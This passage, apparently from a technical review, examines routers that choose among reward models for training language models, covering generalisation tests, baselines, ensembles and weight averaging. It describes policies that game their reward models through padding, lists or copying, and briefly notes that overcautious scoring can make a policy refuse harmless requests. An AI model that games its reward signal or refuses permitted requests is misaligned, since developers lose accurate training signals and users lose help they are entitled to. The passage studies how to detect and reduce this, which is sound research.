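To test whether a router generalises to new prompts, a developer sets aside some prompts before training and keeps all the response pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split. RM-Bench, one of the two training sets for BayesianRouter's offline stage, has nine pairs for each of its 1,327 prompts. If a developer moved a random 20% of those pairs into a test set, almost every test prompt would also appear in training.

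Wu and Lu used the official test split of HelpSteer3, their other training set. They kept the 1,723 pairs that at least one of the four reward models got right. The offline router was right on 90.31% of them and the best single model on 81.43%. Dropping the other pairs raises every accuracy and puts the oracle at 100%. It doesn't affect the captured share of the headroom (the gap between the best single model and the oracle), because every method would have got those pairs wrong. That share is

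(90.31 − 81.43) / (100 − 81.43) = 48%

The gain amounts to 153 pairs, which is far too many to be chance.

The router may have learned which reward model better judges each kind of pair, or only which one reflects the particular preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators. Suppose those annotators prefer bulleted answers and one reward model scores such answers higher. Sending that model every pair in which only one response has bullets would raise accuracy on HelpSteer3, but not on a dataset whose annotators don't care about bullets. A test set with similar prompts and different annotators would distinguish these explanations.

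### New domains

The strictest way to test whether a router generalises is to leave one domain out of training, test the router on that domain, and repeat this for each domain. A developer can also hold out whole benchmarks, but this is a weaker test because the benchmarks can share subjects with the training data. Zhang and colleagues held out benchmarks to test their router, which chooses between a judge's direct and reasoning modes. They trained it on 20,000 general pairs and 20,000 maths and code pairs, then tested it on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 with the same judge models, prompts and sampling temperature.

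Wu and Lu used RewardBench 2, again keeping only pairs that some model got right:

| | Familiar pairs (1,723) | RewardBench 2 pairs (2,939) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 79.80% | 84.48% |
| Majority vote | 83.17% | 85.64% |
| Best single model | 81.43% | 87.65% |
| Offline router | 90.31% | 87.92% |
| Offline router without its classification head | 89.73% | 87.34% |
| Offline router with a larger encoder | 90.77% | 88.06% |

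The router's lead over the best single model shrinks from 8.88 points to 0.27, and the share of the headroom it captures falls from 48% to 2%. Without the classification head, the router does worse than the best single model.

The 0.27 points come from eight pairs, 2,584 right against 2,576. The results by domain show how little that means. The percentages imply the number of pairs in each domain:

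| Domain | Pairs | Router | Best single model overall | Best single model in this domain | Router's lead over the best overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 957 | 84.85% | 84.33% | 84.33% | +5 pairs |
| Precise instructions | 282 | 65.60% | 68.44% | 70.92% | −8 |
| Maths | 372 | 86.83% | 81.18% | 90.05% | +21 |
| Safety | 1,000 | 96.20% | 96.00% | 97.60% | +2 |
| Focus | 328 | 92.07% | 95.73% | 95.73% | −12 |

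The difference in accuracy between two methods depends only on the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The last column implies at least 48 such pairs, 28 that the router gets right and 20 that it gets wrong. With exactly 48, the standard error of the difference is √48 / 2,939, or 0.24 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.73 points. More such pairs would widen the interval.

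Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the pairs as independent. Up to three pairs share one prompt and one good response, and a reward model that scores that response too low can get all three wrong. If outcomes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, three pairs carry only as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

Whether the router beats the best single model also depends on the mix of domains. Focus makes up 28% of RewardBench 2's 1,763 prompts outside Ties, but only 11% of the pairs Wu and Lu kept. If the accuracies above held for the benchmark's own mix, the router would trail the best single model by about half a point. With all five domains weighted equally, both would score 85.1%. Wu and Lu probably dropped more than the pairs that all four models got wrong. Each prompt has three rejected responses, which makes 5,289 pairs, and if they had dropped only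 the pairs that all four got wrong, the best single model would be right on 49% of the full set, which is below chance.

The router also did not reliably choose the best model for each task. A small Skywork model is the best of the four on both maths and precise instructions. On maths the router scored between random choice and the Skywork model, but on precise instructions it scored slightly below random choice (65.96%). It beat each individual model only on factuality.

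Wu and Lu blame the limited scale, diversity or domain coverage of the preference data, and take the result as a reason to keep updating the router online. A variant with a frozen encoder and a newly trained scoring layer did somewhat better, scoring 91.31% on familiar pairs and 88.35% on RewardBench 2. That is about 21 pairs ahead of the best single model, or 6% of the headroom. The spread over three runs was ±0.04 points, or about one pair. But each run retrained the router and tested it on the same pairs, so the spread doesn't show how much the result would vary on other pairs.

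LASeR's classifier baseline also had to work outside its training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on 80% of RewardBench's 2,985 examples to map a prompt to one of four reward models, then used it to choose the labeller while a policy trained on reasoning tasks. The classifier did slightly worse than random choice with Llama as the policy (74.60% against 74.74%) and slightly better with Mistral-7B (58.65% against 58.32%). They argue that such a classifier needs prompts from the target distribution, each marked with a suitable reward model, which developers rarely have. They don't report how often it picked a suitable reward model on RewardBench itself, so it's unclear whether what it learned didn't transfer or it learned very little in the first place.

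The bandit trained on WildChat and then frozen transferred better. On the reasoning tasks, it nearly matched a bandit that learned during the run. This is encouraging, but the domains weren't entirely new to it, since WildChat includes maths and factual questions. Exp3, which ignores the prompt, had also done as well as LinUCB on these tasks, so the frozen bandit may have carried over only a general preference for the stronger reward models. Shuffling its choices among the batches would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the bandit gained nothing from matching reward models to prompts.

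Routers among language models can fail badly on new tasks. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested three trained routers on tasks absent from their training data:

| | BARP, the paper's own router | Largest model for every prompt | GraphRouter | RouterDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.24 | 68.62 | 64.29 | 39.06 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 83.72 | 83.96 | 70.87 | 69.60 |
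| HpQA (question answering) | 46.29 | 40.93 | 22.20 | 25.00 |
| Average | 66.08 | 64.50 | 52.45 | 44.55 |

RouterDC and GraphRouter learned from every model's result on each training prompt, whereas BARP learned only from the result of the model it chose. BARP's lead over the largest model comes entirely from HpQA. It is slightly behind on the other two tasks, as one would expect if it mostly picked the largest model there. The table does not include cost, so a router that matched the largest model's score with cheaper models could still be useful.

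The reward models themselves can also fail on a new domain. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often destabilised policy training or made it collapse. Its developers therefore drew prompts from the reward model's own training data and left out maths and competitive programming, where they trusted automatic checks more. Including the maths prompts had lowered the score on AIME25, a competition maths benchmark, by 2%. If every model in a pool fails this way, a router can't help by choosing among them. A test on a new domain should therefore report the oracle's accuracy on all the pairs, including those that every model gets wrong.

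### Responses from a changed policy

The policy's writing changes during training, so a router has to handle changing responses even if the prompts stay the same. To test whether it can, a developer saves copies of the policy at several points in training and has each copy answer the same prompts. The developer then labels pairs of responses from each copy and compares a frozen router with the best single model at each point.

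Wu and Lu replayed labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 because, they note, people can't label a live policy's responses in real time. But those pairs don't change as the policy trains, so the replay can't test whether a router generalises to the policy's changing responses. Labelling saved responses after the run would test this. For maths or code, a program can do much of the labelling by pairing a response that passes a check with one that fails. An exact check is safer here than a language-model judge. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that scores from the two methods differed by 13 points on MMLU and 10.3 on the medical questions of MedQA, and it recommends reporting both.

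The best reward model early in training may not be the best one later. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes how a reward model trained on older responses becomes inaccurate as the policy moves away from them. Adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses sped up training on potentially harmful questions. Reward models probably decline at different rates. In *Nemotron-Cascade*'s experiments, larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses from the policy better.

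Success on new domains doesn't guarantee success on reworded responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studied implicit reward models, which score a response by how probable a language model finds it, usually relative to a reference model. These implicit models were less robust than generative reward models to changes in wording, but did as well or better when the domain changed. If a router's pool contains both kinds, the best choice could depend on whether the wording or the domain has changed.

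How a router reacts when the policy changes depends on the router's inputs. RODOS picks a reward model from the prompt alone with a fixed network, so it makes the same choice for a given prompt even if the responses change and another reward model becomes more accurate. BayesianRouter uses the responses, so its choice can change, but its encoder may not have been trained on text like the new responses. LASeR uses only prompts, but it turns them into vectors with the policy itself, so the same prompt gives the bandit a different context as the policy's weights change. For the same reason, a developer can't simply move a LASeR bandit from a Llama policy to a Mistral one.

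### A reward model added to the pool

A developer can test whether a router generalises to new reward models by training it with one model missing, then adding that model using whatever data would be available in practice. The developer should then compare the result with a router trained on the full pool from the start. Repeating the test with each model missing in turn shows whether the router can handle only new models that resemble those already in the pool.

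The work involved varies by design:

| Design | What adding a reward model requires |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rule by task | Finding the tasks it judges best and editing the table |
| RODOS or ARLISS | Training a model or adapter on the new domain's pairs and retraining the router |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage | Running the new model on the 50,402 labelled pairs and training its two vectors |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | Giving the new model a starting belief, then letting the bandit try it |
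| LASeR | Giving the new model a fresh matrix and vector, then letting the bandit try it |
| ArmoRM | Collecting ratings for the new quality, fitting a head and retraining the gate |
| RLAR | Writing a description of the new model |

The frozen-encoder result suggests that a developer might be able to train only the new vectors in BayesianRouter's offline stage and leave the encoder unchanged. But an encoder trained on the records of four reward models may not capture features that matter only for a fifth.

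A bandit's starting values determine whether it tries a new model. In the earlier LinUCB example, the two models had values of 0.867 and 0.875. A new model with a predicted reward of 0 would get a bonus of 1, so the router would try it at once. With Thompson sampling, suppose an existing model has a well-established average reward of 0.5 and the router's belief about the new model's reward has a mean of 0. If that belief has a variance of 1, the router draws a higher value for the new model about 31% of the time. If the variance is 0.02, the value Wu and Lu use with offline scores, that falls to about one time in 5,000.

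When a new reward model is added also matters. A bandit reward based on the DPO loss is higher for reward models that agree with earlier labels, so a more accurate new model that disagrees with them can score worse than the models it should replace. In LASeR, a developer could add the new model at the start of an iteration, when the policy and the reference model are identical and no response has an advantage yet. Similarly, in *OrcaRouter* (2026), which describes a bandit for routing among language models, the pool changes only between intervals.

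Some routers can use a new model without any record of its performance. Yu and colleagues added two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to ReCal's pool only at test time, by describing them in the router's prompt. They conclude that the router can generalise to unseen models. A higher score after adding a model is weak evidence of this by itself, because a strong model can raise the average even if the router picks at random. A better test compares the router with random choice from the enlarged pool and with using the new model for every query.

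### Retraining in a new setting

Most of the generalisation experiments in LASeR's appendices train a new bandit for each setting. They show how widely the method works, but not whether a trained router transfers. In these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues report that:

- With Mistral-7B as the policy on WildChat, LASeR won 58.72% of comparisons against the leaderboard's best reward model and 70.61% against random choice.
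- With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the policy and four reward models of similar size, it won 54.44% against the best reward model and 55.78% against the agreement ensemble.
- With a pool made up of the best reward model in each RewardBench category, it won 57.21% against the agreement ensemble.
- With Mistral-7B on LongBench, it was ahead of the best reward model on two of the four task types and behind on the other two, never by more than 0.34 points.

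Their test with up to four extra, weaker reward models doesn't show how a trained bandit handles a newcomer either.

The experiments on out-of-distribution tasks measure something different. Nguyen and colleagues trained policies on StrategyQA and MMLU and tested them on CommonsenseQA. They also trained policies on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, a harder set of maths problems.

| Labels from | Llama: CommonsenseQA | Llama: MATH | Mistral: CommonsenseQA | Mistral: MATH |
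| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaderboard's best reward model | 67.59% | 31.54% | 60.46% | 18.08% |
| Random reward model | 68.31% | 30.21% | 60.61% | 16.96% |
| LASeR | 69.26% | 31.67% | 61.65% | 18.97% |

LASeR's policies did best in all four columns, although the lead on MATH with Llama was only 0.13 points. No router runs during these tests, so they show that what the policy learned carries over to related tasks but don't test whether the router would choose well on them.

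### Baselines for every test

The same few comparisons are needed whichever kind of generalisation a developer tests:

- Random choice from the same pool, with the same amount of policy training. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) shows why this is worth including. It tested a router that sends each item either to a set of judging programs or to a language-model judge. Even though its training labels came from the true answers, the router barely beat random selection.
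- The best single model in hindsight. LASeR's lead on the reasoning tasks is 1.45 points over Zephyr, the leaderboard's favourite, but 1.19 over Qwen, which turned out to be the best of the four. Picking the winner on the test data slightly favours this baseline, so a developer should also report the model that did best on separate development data.
- A domain-only router. On Wu and Lu's RewardBench 2 pairs, one chosen in hindsight would get 48 more pairs right than their trained router. It may also need few labels. On maths, the Skywork model leads the best overall model by about nine points. If exactly one of the two is right on 20% of maths pairs, a sample of 100 would put the Skywork model ahead about 97% of the time.
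- A confidence interval for the difference between the router and each baseline. The simplest method is to resample whole prompts with replacement a few thousand times, recompute the difference each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Retraining the router with several random seeds measures a separate source of variation. To distinguish a gain as small as 0.27 points from zero, a developer would need at least 8,500 independent pairs.

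## Choosing between a router, an ensemble and one general reward model

A router that beats every baseline drawn from its own pool may still be the wrong choice, because the developer could have put the same effort into a better general reward model, an ensemble that runs the whole pool, or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. These options differ in accuracy and in how easily a policy can exploit them.

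### One general reward model

The simplest alternative is to train one reward model on more and better data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million after curation, and trained eight reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their best 8-billion-parameter model in the main series averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Even their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2, although it trailed the 70-billion-parameter model on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

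These results depended on curation as well as quantity. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the starting data, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to outperform the 70-billion-parameter model. People first checked a small set of labels. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the process focused on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In one test, filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. A developer with good labels for a domain where a general model is weak could use them to improve that model in the same way, instead of building a specialist and a router.

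Specialists can still be better in particular domains. On JudgeBench, which consists of difficult pairs with objectively right answers, Liu and colleagues compared their models with language models that reason before judging:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| o3-mini with high reasoning effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
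| Better of the two in each domain | 76.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 100 | 88.9 |

A domain-only router over these two would score 2.7 points above o3-mini alone and would need the slower judge only for reasoning and coding. The coding scores are consistent with a test set of only 42 pairs, so the perfect score on coding is weaker evidence than it appears.

Adding a specialist to a general model helps only in domains where the specialist is better. Improving the general model in those domains reduces the gain from routing, while improving it where it already leads does not affect the gain. For example, Liu and colleagues trained an experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on the curated pairs plus rejected pairs with the labels reversed. It averages 86.5 on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1 for the ordinary version. LMUnit is better than the ordinary version on factuality and Ties,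 and adding it would raise the average by 1.9 points. With the experimental version, LMUnit leads only on Ties, and the gain would fall to 1.0 point.

These comparisons date from July 2025, and o3-mini is old by 2026 standards. Skywork's lead among conventional reward models in June 2026 doesn't show how it compares with the newest general judges. Feng and colleagues' experiments are more relevant because they compared their routing agent, RLAR, with GPT-5 as the only judge. RLAR won by less than two points on both policies. Routing can therefore add little when the developer can afford to run a strong general judge throughout training. The case for specialists remains strongest for answers that a program can check and for fields missing from the general model's training data.

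### What an ensemble can prevent

Most work on ensembles of reward models aims to reduce reward overoptimisation rather than improve accuracy. Researchers usually measure overoptimisation by training the policy on a small proxy reward model and using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The policy is overoptimised when its proxy score keeps rising while its gold score falls.

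Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The mean simply averages them. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

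Suppose four reward models score a concise answer and a padded one, and Model 4 greatly overrates padding. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are:

| | Concise answer | Padded answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models 1, 2 and 3, each | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Model 4 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Worst case | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 1.5 | 0.5 |

One faulty model is enough to make the mean favour padding, while the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules favour the concise answer. Experiments by Coste and colleagues fit this pattern. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the proxies' training labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not. With PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty, with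 a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the initial policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

The five copies shared the same pretrained network, so they were likely to share some faults. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five language models with different seeds and fine-tuning each into five reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data, but given 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked a different one first more than half the time. On a summarisation task, best-of-n responses selected by an ensemble from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one run and 85.3% for the average single reward model.

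Even the more varied ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with one, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. In the example above, if all four models gave the padded answer 5.0, each of the three rules would also give it 5.0.

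*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) suggests that using different model families is not enough either. Its reward was the average judgement of four language models from four families, one of them the policy itself. This reward was smoother than a single judge's, but in long runs it kept rising while true accuracy on GSM8K fell. Averaging is the weakest of the three rules against a single faulty judge, so penalising disagreement could still help.

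### Averaging the weights

An ensemble has to run every member. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by averaging the members' weights into one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. They fine-tune the members from the same pretrained language model, varying the data order, the training settings and the starting checkpoint.

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary neural networks normally produces a useless one. It works for these reward models because shared pretraining keeps them close enough that a blend of two is at least as accurate as the two are on average. If two reward models are right on 70% and 74% of pairs, an equal blend should be right on at least 72%. Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging weights handles wrong labels better than averaging scores, because each run memorises wrong labels in its own way and averaging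 the weights weakens what the runs don't have in common.

On summarisation, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The policy's true quality still fell eventually, but later than with the single model, and averaging more models delayed the fall further. The method can't replace a router over downloaded reward models, because models with different architectures or pretraining have no matching weights to average. It also produces one fixed model, so a developer can't use the maths specialist only for maths prompts.

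### Overoptimisation when a router picks the model

An ensemble can penalise disagreement because it has every model's score, whereas a router calls only one model and can't detect disagreement. If the router always sends a certain kind of prompt to the same model, the policy can exploit that model's faults on all those prompts, just as if it were the only reward model in training. In the example, a router that sends essay prompts to Model 4 gives the padded answer the full 5.0 because the other three models don't score it.

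Routers that read the responses create another opportunity for reward hacking. If a bulleted answer is more likely to go to a lenient reward model, the policy can raise its score by adding bullets, even if no model in the pool gives higher scores for bullets. A router that uses only the prompt doesn't have this problem. Bandits that select for low DPO loss add to the risk, because they can pick reward models that share the policy's learned faults.

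Choosing at random gives a different result. Suppose the router picks model n with a fixed probability pₙ, whatever the prompt or response. The expected score of response y to prompt x is

E[score] = Σ pₙ × rₙ(x, y)

which is exactly the weighted average that an ensemble would compute. In basic policy-gradient training, each update is the score multiplied by a direction that doesn't depend on the reward model, so the expected update is the same too. Random routing therefore provides a mean ensemble for one call per response. The price is extra noise:

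variance of the score = Σ pₙ × (rₙ(x, y) − weighted average)²

If the router chooses each reward model with equal probability, the padded answer has an expected score of 2.0 and a variance of (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3. Over 100 independent choices for such answers, the standard deviation of the average score is about 0.17. More data reduces this noise but doesn't remove the bias towards padding. As Coste and colleagues point out, averaging does not prevent a policy from exploiting one ensemble member that overestimates the reward, and random routing has the same problem.

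With equal probabilities, this variance is also the quantity that uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts. A router can estimate it with two calls instead of one for every model. If it draws two models independently and they give scores a and b, then

reward = (a + b) / 2 − λ × (a − b)² / 2

has the same expected value as the full uncertainty-weighted reward. For the padded answer with λ = 0.5, both draws are from Models 1 to 3 in 9 cases out of 16, which gives 1.0. One draw is Model 4 in 6 cases out of 16, which gives −1.0, and both are Model 4 in the remaining case, which gives 5.0. The average is 0.5, as in the table. This is only arithmetic, and the individual rewards would be noisy, but it shows that a router need not run the whole pool to penalise disagreement.

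Another way to detect doubtful scores is to estimate uncertainty from the chosen model alone, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes. Xu and colleagues' router uses one reward model's uncertainty to decide when to call a stronger judge. The estimated uncertainty may still be low when the model is wrong.

Random routing is safer with DPO, because DPO uses only the label, not the size of the score. Three of the four models score the concise answer higher, so random choice labels it as better 75% of the time, however much Model 4 overrates padding. If similar pairs recur, the expected loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.75, or m ≈ 1.10, where m is the policy's margin in favour of the concise answer. When all the models agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so disagreement limits how far the policy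 moves. A majority vote would remove this limit by labelling every such pair the same way.

The noise may matter more in practice. In Wu and Lu's experiments, random routing scored below a majority vote on all five benchmarks. Weighting each pair by the share of reward models that agreed with the majority beat the plain vote on four of the five, so information about disagreement seems to have helped. These benchmark scores, measured after training, don't show whether any policy had begun to exploit its reward models.

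A limited search found no experiment that tracks proxy and gold scores while a router chooses among separate reward models. Nguyen and colleagues cite overoptimisation as a reason for LASeR, and Wu and Lu cite it for BayesianRouter, but their main experiments measure accuracy and win rates. Wu and Lu also leave PPO out of scope.

The closest test is of routing inside one reward model. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, built a reward model with one expert that is always active and seven others, of which a gate activates two, four or six for each token. They argue that the policy can exploit a flawed expert if the gate keeps choosing it, so they merge the experts into an ordinary network before training the policy. The results were mixed, and routing did not always make overoptimisation worse. With four experts active, the merged model's gold score rose sooner and then held fairly steady. With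 six, the merged model reached a higher peak but then declined, while the unmerged model kept improving for most of the run.

The evidence is also limited because Fu and Xue's gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their faults. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a gold model of this kind revealed less reward hacking than a separate language-model judge. The reward models were also weak. The ordinary one built on TinyLlama was right on only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs, which is worse than guessing.

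Routing to rubric graders doesn't avoid the problem either. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score on the training rubrics rose to 72%.

### Why scores from different models don't mix

Reward models differ in the level and spread of their scores, so mixing their scores for one prompt can distort reinforcement learning. Suppose GRPO samples four equally good responses, and a router sends two to Model A and two to Model B. Model A gives 12.0 and 11.0, while Model B gives 0.5 and 0.9. The group mean is 6.1, and the advantages are about 1.09, 0.91, −1.03 and −0.96. The training signal depends almost entirely on which model scored each response. If the router bases its choice on the response, the policy will learn to write responses that the router sends to Model A. When scores are used for reinforcement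 learning, all responses to one prompt should therefore go to the same reward model.

Differences in score scale between reward models still matter when a router uses only one model per prompt. PPO's penalty for drift has the same weight on every prompt, so if one model's scores vary by several units and another's by hundredths, the policy may drift far on the first model's prompts and hardly move on the second's. A developer can reduce this difference by dividing each model's scores by their typical spread on a shared set of prompts.

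Levels also matter for ensembles. A minimum or median is meaningless if each model adds a different constant to its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a term to the training loss,

η × (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))²

which pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would move towards 0.75 and −0.75, with the same difference. A developer who downloads finished reward models can't change their training, but can subtract each model's average score over the same few responses to the prompt. Averaging has no problem with levels, since constants don't affect the ranking, but it does have one with spread, because the model with the widest scores dominates. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues' ensemble of averaged scores did worse on reasoning than choosing reward models at random.

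GRPO's standardising removes differences in level and spread between reward models, but it can also turn near-ties into large advantages. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), which studies training with several rewards for each response, describes groups in which length scores all fell between 0.61 and 0.76. Standardising gave these small differences a large weight, which the paper offers as one possible reason for a rival method's weaker results. With a router, dividing each model's scores by their typical spread across a batch, instead of their spread on one prompt, would keep near-ties small.

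### Finding faults in one model and in several

A developer with one reward model has one set of faults to look for. If the model is biased towards lists, the bias can appear on any prompt, and correcting the model corrects it everywhere. With a router, the developer must test each reward model and also the router, because a sound reward model can still give bad labels on prompts that should have gone to another model. The developer also needs a log of which model scored each response to trace unwanted behaviour in the policy to its source.

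Eisenstein and colleagues found faults by tracking simple statistics during training, such as answer length, the share of answers with lists, and the amount of copied text, and comparing them with the preference data. With a router, these statistics should be computed separately for each reward model. Suppose one model scores 20% of the prompts and raises the share of answers with lists on those prompts from 8% to 50%, while the share on the other prompts stays at 8%. The overall share rises to only 16.4%, which is easy to overlook.

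Having several models also makes some faults easier to find, because the models that did not score a response can be used to check it. In a pool of four equally large models, rescoring 5% of the responses with the other three adds 15% to the scoring compute. A growing gap between the chosen model's preferences and the others' is a warning sign, especially if it appears on only one kind of prompt. The models should come from different pretraining runs, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that models from the same run overrated responses chosen by one another. Cross-checking cannot reveal a fault that all the models share, so people or a program still need to check some responses.

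### Matching the method to the situation

A system can combine these methods by running four equally large models on safety-critical prompts and one on the rest. If 10% of prompts are safety-critical, this takes an average of 1.3 calls per response, compared with four for a full ensemble. A fixed rule should determine which prompts get the extra models, because a bandit that learns by trial would sometimes try an unsuitable model on a dangerous request. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LASeR doesn't explicitly address safety when it selects a reward model. With worst-case scoring, however, a single overcautious model can make the policy refuse harmless requests.

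| Situation | Where to start | Reason | When to reconsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One domain | The reward model that does best on that domain's labelled pairs | Domain-level routing has nothing to choose between | True quality falls during training: try an ensemble or averaged weights |
| Stable, known domains | One general model, or a fixed rule if a specialist has a clear lead in some domain | A rule is cheap and easy to audit | Domains overlap, or the best model varies within a domain |
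| Unknown or changing mix | One general model, with regular tests on fresh prompts | A learned router may fail on unfamiliar prompts | Fresh labelled pairs show a gain that a router can capture |
| Tight memory | One small general model, or averaged weights if the developer trains the reward models | Routers and ensembles both keep a pool available | A specialist is small enough to fit, or prompts can be sorted in advance |
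| Safety-critical prompts | Several reward models with different origins, a penalty for disagreement, and human checks | One model's fault is less likely to decide the reward | Refusals of harmless requests increase, or people find a fault that all the models share |
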